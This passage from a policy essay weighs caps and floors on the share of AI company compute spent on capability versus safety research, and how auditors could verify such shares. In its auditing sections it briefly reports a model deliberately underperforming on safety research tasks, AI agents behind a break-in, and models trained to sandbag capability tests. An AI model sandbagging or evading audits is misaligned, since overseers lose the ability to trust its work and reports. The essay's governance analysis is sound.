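Nine months is slightly less than Larsen and Dean's estimate of a year. The two calculations start from different assumptions, so their rough agreement is mildly reassuring at best. A cap on the number of chips would hold capability research back for longer, but it would become much stricter every year.

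Triggers make a commitment easier to accept, because it takes effect only if AI becomes as capable as the people worried about it expect. A company that doubts models will soon reach 205 on the index gives up little by promising 25% at that point. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, treats such triggers as one of four features that distinguish pacing proposals, along with the safeguards a proposal requires, the limits it puts on research inputs, and what someone has to verify.

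The timing of ptd's trigger is hard to reconcile with Gan's model. ptd proposes that the safety share rise with capability, starting at a score of 205, only five points below the estimated level at which AI outperforms the top experts. In Gan's model, the best policy spends most heavily at the start and returns to the minimum by the halfway point in capability. Under that model, a company that waited for 205 would miss most of the period when safety work does the most good.

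A late trigger would make more sense if safety research became far more productive with better models to study, as Amodei's argument about the weak models of 2023 suggests. Gan calculates that its productivity would have to more than triple between the start and the end of the period for safety compute to rise relative to customers' compute, and even that might not be enough. Agents that do alignment research could plausibly bring such a gain, but nobody has shown that they will.

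Combining the rules seems better than choosing one. A modest floor could start now and protect the early work, while a cap could take effect once models reached a stated capability. The two-minimum option from August is fairly close to this, since the government would keep adjusting the minimums to measured capability.

### Objections

Any share gives a company a reason to relabel its work. Under a 25% floor, a team that trains models to follow instructions could call its work safety research, and under a 15% cap it would have an even stronger reason to. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, doubt that any definition can sort work precisely by its effect. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than leave real capability research outside the limit. They also think small jobs can go in either category,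 since only jobs that use a lot of compute matter much.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in the full web version of their proposal, warn that a company could also gradually start misclassifying capability work as safety work without anyone intending to deceive. The August proposal avoids this distinction by letting a company count any work towards the 25% as long as it publishes nearly all the code and results. Publishing would give competitors any capability advance. Whether outsiders could check such claims is a separate problem. Both solutions make work that improves capability and safety together less attractive, and some of that work may be among the most useful for safety.

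Required shares could also waste compute. In Gan's formula, raising the safety share from 5% to 25% multiplies safety compute by five but speeds up learning by only 62%. A company with few good experiments ready might repeat tests to reach its quota. Similarly, the 70% minimum for customers helps nobody if customers don't want that much compute. For now they seem to want it, since Anthropic reports that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply.

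Waste is a weaker objection to a cap on capability research than to a floor for safety research, because a cap slows development by taking chips away from capability research, even if those chips then sit idle. A floor does waste chips if the safety team can't use its full share, but that may be worth accepting while the team builds up enough projects. A company could reduce the waste by phasing the floor in over several months.

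Rivals who don't sign are a bigger obstacle for caps than for floors. Suppose one of two companies with equal compute cuts capability research to 15% of its compute while the other stays at 66%. If progress follows the square root of compute, the second company advances about twice as fast. Few companies would accept that alone, so a strict cap probably needs a law or an agreement. Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need the government's support. A floor that takes compute from customers doesn't slow a company's research directly, but it reduces the revenue that pays for future chips.

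A similar concern applies to foreign rivals. Parrack argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the United States has room to slow down because its AI compute is about nine times China's. If American companies put 15% of their compute into capability research, they would still use 1.35 times China's total compute. At 5%, they would use less than half of China's total, so the August minimums would put much more of the lead at risk.

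Parrack also considers how the argument could fail. China might pool its compute while American companies keep theirs separate. If five American companies of equal size each held to 15%, each would have about a quarter as much research compute as a Chinese project that used all of its compute. Export controls on chips could also fail. Lifland and colleagues, however, argue that an American slowdown would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to copy and fewer research advances to steal.

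Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, raises the more basic problem that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice. This lets supporters claim benefits that would never appear and opponents attack plans that nobody has made. The 15% cap, published the day before, partly addresses the problem by specifying a number, a date and a resource. Leicht expects governments to try pacing soon, whether or not anyone has designed it well, which is a good reason to work out the details of even imperfect proposals.

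A company has to choose a share before anyone knows how much safety research its future models will need. Gan tested 13 cases that differ in how safety research works, looking for the constant split that would do least badly across all of them. In the ten cases where safety research didn't also advance capability, this split came within 0.15 percentage points of the best constant split for each case. When safety research did advance capability, the gap reached almost 6 points, because the company had room for more safety work than it had planned.

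This suggests that uncertainty about how well safety research works is a poor reason to delay choosing a share. But a share can be close to the best choice for the sacrifice a company will accept and still be far too small. In one of the 13 cases, danger continues after the company reaches its final capability level, and the chosen split leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. Only a larger sacrifice or a slower pace would lower that risk.

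The fourth option from August, a ceiling on risk, would adjust automatically, because a company would have to do more safety work whenever assessors judged the danger to be higher. The ceiling would have to be low, since a 1% risk each month compounds to about 17% over 18 months. Assessors would also have to be able to tell 1% from 3%, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such judgements are subjective and open to government incompetence or abuse. A share of compute is a cruder target but easier to measure, because a company can count its chips.

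## Can outsiders check how a company divides its AI labour?

An outside auditor with good access could probably confirm that an AI company had moved most of its capability compute to other uses. Confirming that safety's share of compute had risen by a few percentage points would be much harder, because the company could produce the same change on paper by relabelling a small part of its capability work. How a company divides its AI labour is harder to audit than how it divides its compute.

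### How a verified disclosure would work

In November 2026, members of the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies regularly publish how they use their compute and let an outside auditor check the figures. They call these reports verified compute allocation disclosures. Lifland argues that nearly every limit on AI research depends on something like them, including limits that aren't stated in terms of compute. For example, if a company promised not to use a new model for research for 90 days, an auditor couldn't confirm this without knowing what all the company's chips were doing, because the company could secretly run the model on a single unmonitored cluster.

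Compute is a fairly good resource to audit. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors have workable ways to measure it and that only a few companies have large amounts of it.

In the process Larsen and Dean describe, the company first logs every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs must also include the code, the datasets, and links to any agents or further jobs that the job started. Those links matter when agents do the research, because one agent can launch fifty experiments that no person requested.

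Next, the company converts its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Suppose it has 100 old chips and 100 new ones that each do four times as much work, and it gives its safety team 20 of the old ones. The team has 10% of the chips but only 4% of the computing capacity. If the company rates the new chips at only twice the old ones, the team's share appears to be nearly 7%. A new chip may improve more in speed than in memory, so there isn't one correct ratio. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish the ratios they use.

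AI classifiers and staff then sort the jobs into capability research and other work, and the company estimates how much compute sat idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 non-capability projects. The company would choose the 30 at random, giving larger projects a higher chance of selection.

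For the company in Larsen and Dean's earlier example, the disclosures would show capability research falling from 64% to 19% of compute and safety and other non-capability research rising from 4% to 11%. (The figures of 66% and 20% given earlier also count customer traffic that the company later uses for training.)

Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, then move them to documents where false statements have more serious legal consequences, such as financial filings. Anthropic's filing for a stock-market listing already divides its compute costs, which were $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Most of that went to research and development, and an estimated share of less than a third went to serving Claude customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Regular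 disclosure therefore looks feasible, although separating research from serving customers is much easier than separating safety from capability.

### What counts as capability research

Larsen and Dean count work that improves both capability and safety as capability research. Westover and Sheffield set three requirements for a definition. Limiting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially. The limit should still do so when companies rename or rearrange their work to avoid it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify an activity, even if they disagree about how much it advances capability.

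Counting everything an AI company does as capability research would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield exempt some work anyway, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety. They also think giving customers access to models spreads power and information.

Their preference for counting too much as capability research makes sense. If an auditor wrongly counts a safety project, the company has to fit it under its cap and may shrink it. But wrongly exempting a type of capability research makes the cap ineffective, because the company can then move as much compute into that research as it likes.

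The exemptions most open to dispute are those for what Westover and Sheffield call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". For example, a team that trains a model to stop deleting users' files is doing safety research, but the model may also become better at long programming tasks. If auditors find such cases too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield suggest dropping one or both exemptions.

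Dropping the safety exemption could discourage safety research, though. Under a 15% cap that covered both kinds of research, a company with 11% of its compute in safety research would have only 4% left for capability research. The easiest way to speed up capability research would be to cut safety research. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for accounting rules that limit gaming without discouraging companies from managing risk, and this cap would discourage it.

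### Gaming a reported share

A company can inflate a small share much more easily than it can reduce a large one. The table starts with Larsen and Dean's example and assumes that all the non-capability research is safety research. In the middle column, the company relabels a tenth of its capability research as safety and changes nothing else.

| Use of compute | Original split | After relabelling | After real reallocation |
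|---|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 57.6% | 19% |
| Safety research | 4% | 10.4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic used for training | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that screen for misuse | 4% | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 7% |

Relabelling 6.4 points of compute lifts the company's reported safety share from 4% to 10.4%, almost as high as after the real reallocation. The company would have to relabel 45 points, or 70% of its capability research, to fake the fall in that category from 64% to 19%. A safety floor therefore needs a much more precise audit than a cap on capability research does.

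The published project descriptions would help expose capability research relabelled as safety research. In the middle column, relabelled work makes up 62% of what the company calls safety research, so about 18 of the 30 descriptions would cover it. Even if the share were only 5%, there would be a 79% chance that at least one description covered relabelled work. But the company writes the descriptions, and a reader has to recognize capability research from a short summary.

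Larsen and Dean discuss other weaknesses besides relabelling. Executives could lie, or staff could hide work from their own leaders. A company could also have capability research done on chips outside the audit. Lifland and colleagues give the example of an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back. They suggest that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data. Auditors also can't read what the model did for customers who pay for a private service that keeps no transcripts.

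An auditor therefore has to check that the visible chips do what the company reports and that none are hidden. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* could help detect hidden chips, since it gives outside estimates of the total compute that five leading developers use. These estimates might reveal that a company had hidden half its chips, but probably not a twentieth of them.

### How accurate could an audit be?

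Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. That figure is a forecast for an audit they were still proposing, and they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan. To test the forecast, a separate team could plant mislabelled jobs in a company's log and count how many the auditor finds.

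If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, that accuracy would be good enough for some purposes. A company that reported using 19% for capability research might be using 25%. By the square-root rule in Gan's model, its research would then go about 15% faster than at 19%, which is a small difference compared with the effect of cutting the share from 64%. But an error of six points is larger than the 4% safety share and nearly as large as the relabelling in the table.

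Auditors would need extensive access to get even that close. Lifland and colleagues want them to work inside the companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several outside organizations and give them about the same access as its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would monitor the company's key measures, including how it allocates compute.

Someone also has to pay these auditors. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that California has passed a bill, SB 813, to certify independent AI verifiers by 2028. It also reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in ran on credits paid for by OpenAI, the company under investigation. That doesn't mean OpenAI influenced the findings, but Anderson found that vendors who pay for security certification look for lenient evaluators, and an AI company choosing its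 own auditor would have the same incentive.

Technical checks could eventually reduce the need for outsiders to trust the company. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the method adds 70 to 95 times the normal computation. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 7–10% to the computation needed to serve customers. The proof shows only which model ran, so outsiders couldn't use it to tell a safety experiment from a capability experiment that used the same model.

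The technical tools for verifying an agreement between countries aren't ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a non-expert's summary of the field. Lifland and colleagues think embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough within one country, because a company is unlikely to tamper physically with its own data centres. A government might, so they expect an international agreement to need hardware checks such as devices that monitor network traffic.

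### Publishing the work instead of judging it

Under Lifland and colleagues' August proposal, any published work would count towards the safety minimum, so nobody would have to decide which research qualifies as safety research. A company would have little reason to use that compute for capability research, since it would pay the full cost and publication would share the benefit with every competitor. The auditor would mainly have to check that the company used the compute for the published work.

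Publishing everything could make the research less useful. The most relevant safety experiments often need a company's newest models and production code, which it won't want to reveal. Lifland and colleagues would therefore allow some pre-approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask auditors for more exceptions, but the auditors would make sure any capability advance was still published.

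One proposal is to start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm even if all of it went to capability research. The government could raise the minimum to something like 25% once the rules seemed to produce safety progress without much capability progress.

Published safety research would still help capability to some extent. Lifland and colleagues assume in their modelling that putting 25% of compute into it helps capability as much as putting another 5% into capability research. If a company had only 5% in capability research, the safety research would double its effective capability effort.

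Publishing work also doesn't ensure that it was worth doing. A company could meet its minimum with huge, repetitive experiments that teach little, even if it published all the code. Some useful results would also be dangerous to release, such as a list of ways to evade a company's monitors. As an alternative, Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping the work private and having auditors estimate how much the company's models would gain from it. This would protect secrets, but auditors would have to make the difficult judgements that publication was supposed to avoid.

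Publication seems best suited to research that other developers could use, such as general training methods and tests for deception. It is poorly suited to work that defends one company's own systems.

### Can labour be audited too?

Agents' labour leaves better records than people's because agents run on chips. Larsen and Dean's log would capture the agents' tokens, most of their transcripts and the jobs they started. An auditor could count the tokens almost as easily as the chip-hours, but would have to read the transcripts to learn what many of the agents were working on.

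METR's investigation gives some idea of the cost of an outside check. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that the agents involved in the break-in left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from their message board. METR had to use AI to read them. OpenAI raised its limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and the analysis used roughly $400,000 in credits, or about $300 a transcript with the message board included.

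An auditor could read a random sample of transcripts and sort them by purpose, which should be cheaper than reconstructing an attack. If 10% of transcripts were safety work, a sample of 1,000 would usually estimate that share to within two percentage points. At $300 per transcript, the sample would cost $300,000, which is little for a company that spends billions on compute. The auditor would have to weight the transcripts by length to estimate the share of tokens spent on safety work.

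However, a bigger sample won't correct an AI reader that keeps making the same mistake. Hall and Thompson report that the METR team still had doubts about whether its AI accurately described what the other agents had done. Having people check some of the classifications and using models from different companies would both help.

Even an accurate count would include work that agents did badly, such as the safety research tasks on which GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperformed. An auditor who wants to measure useful labour would also have to test the quality of the results.

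Human labour is harder to audit. Payroll records can confirm that a company employs 200 safety researchers, but not how they spend their days. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) models researchers as dividing their time between implementing ideas, judging experiments and overseeing agents. Implementation leaves code behind, but judging an experiment may leave no record. Lifland and colleagues suggest that whistleblower interviews, backed by harsh penalties, might be enough to verify compute shares. Interviews seem even better suited to human labour, since staff know when their managers have moved them to other work.

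### Would outcomes be better targets?

Outsiders mostly care about the danger, but a share measures only effort. Lifland and colleagues think a well-run limit on risk would be better than a limit on compute shares. A company could respond to a risk limit by withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a safer but less efficient design, neither of which has to change the company's shares. They also note that a constant share causes most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak. They would prefer the delay to come later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with alignment.

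Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against relying on such judgements yet. Westover criticizes an approach in which a company has to convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, comparing this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes might be weaker than expected. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors under pressure could approve dangerous work, and companies might avoid tests in which their models could misbehave.

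Much of this disagreement is about timing, since Lifland and colleagues also expected risk limits to need more preparation than compute rules. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers caps on research compute but still wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. Decisions to block a model will be contested, but Lifland thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the risks themselves.

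Counting incidents avoids some of the guesswork, but the counts arrive late. Galloway (2026), in *Green Scorecards and Fatalities*, makes this point about industrial safety, where a good record shows what has already happened and not how well an organization would cope with something unexpected. Counts are even less useful for rare disasters. If one AI company has a 1% chance of a disaster each month and another has a 3% chance, their chances of a year without one are 89% and 69%, so a clean year would hardly distinguish them. Penalizing companies for every minor incident would also discourage them from looking for incidents.

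Capability is easier to measure than risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One drawback is that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could make a model much better at writing code without changing its pretraining loss.

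Compute has a similar weakness. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of training compute, and the amount used was a reasonable guide to capability, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now gain a lot of capability from later training and from data that other models generate. This is a good reason to count experiments and data generation as capability research, as Larsen and Dean do, not just large training runs.

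The think tank IFP proposes identifying the kinds of automated research most likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for them, without rating whole companies. Only a company that crossed the threshold would have a reason to move resources elsewhere, for example to serving customers. An auditor would still have to classify research and trace where the resources went.

Shares and capability tests are probably more useful together than alone. The tests could guide changes to the required shares. They could also reveal a false disclosure, provided that auditors check whether a company has trained its models to underperform on them, as Lifland and colleagues suggest. If a company reported cutting capability research from 64% to 19% and its models kept improving at the old pace, it might have found a more efficient method, but the auditor would have good reason to look for hidden or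 mislabelled compute.
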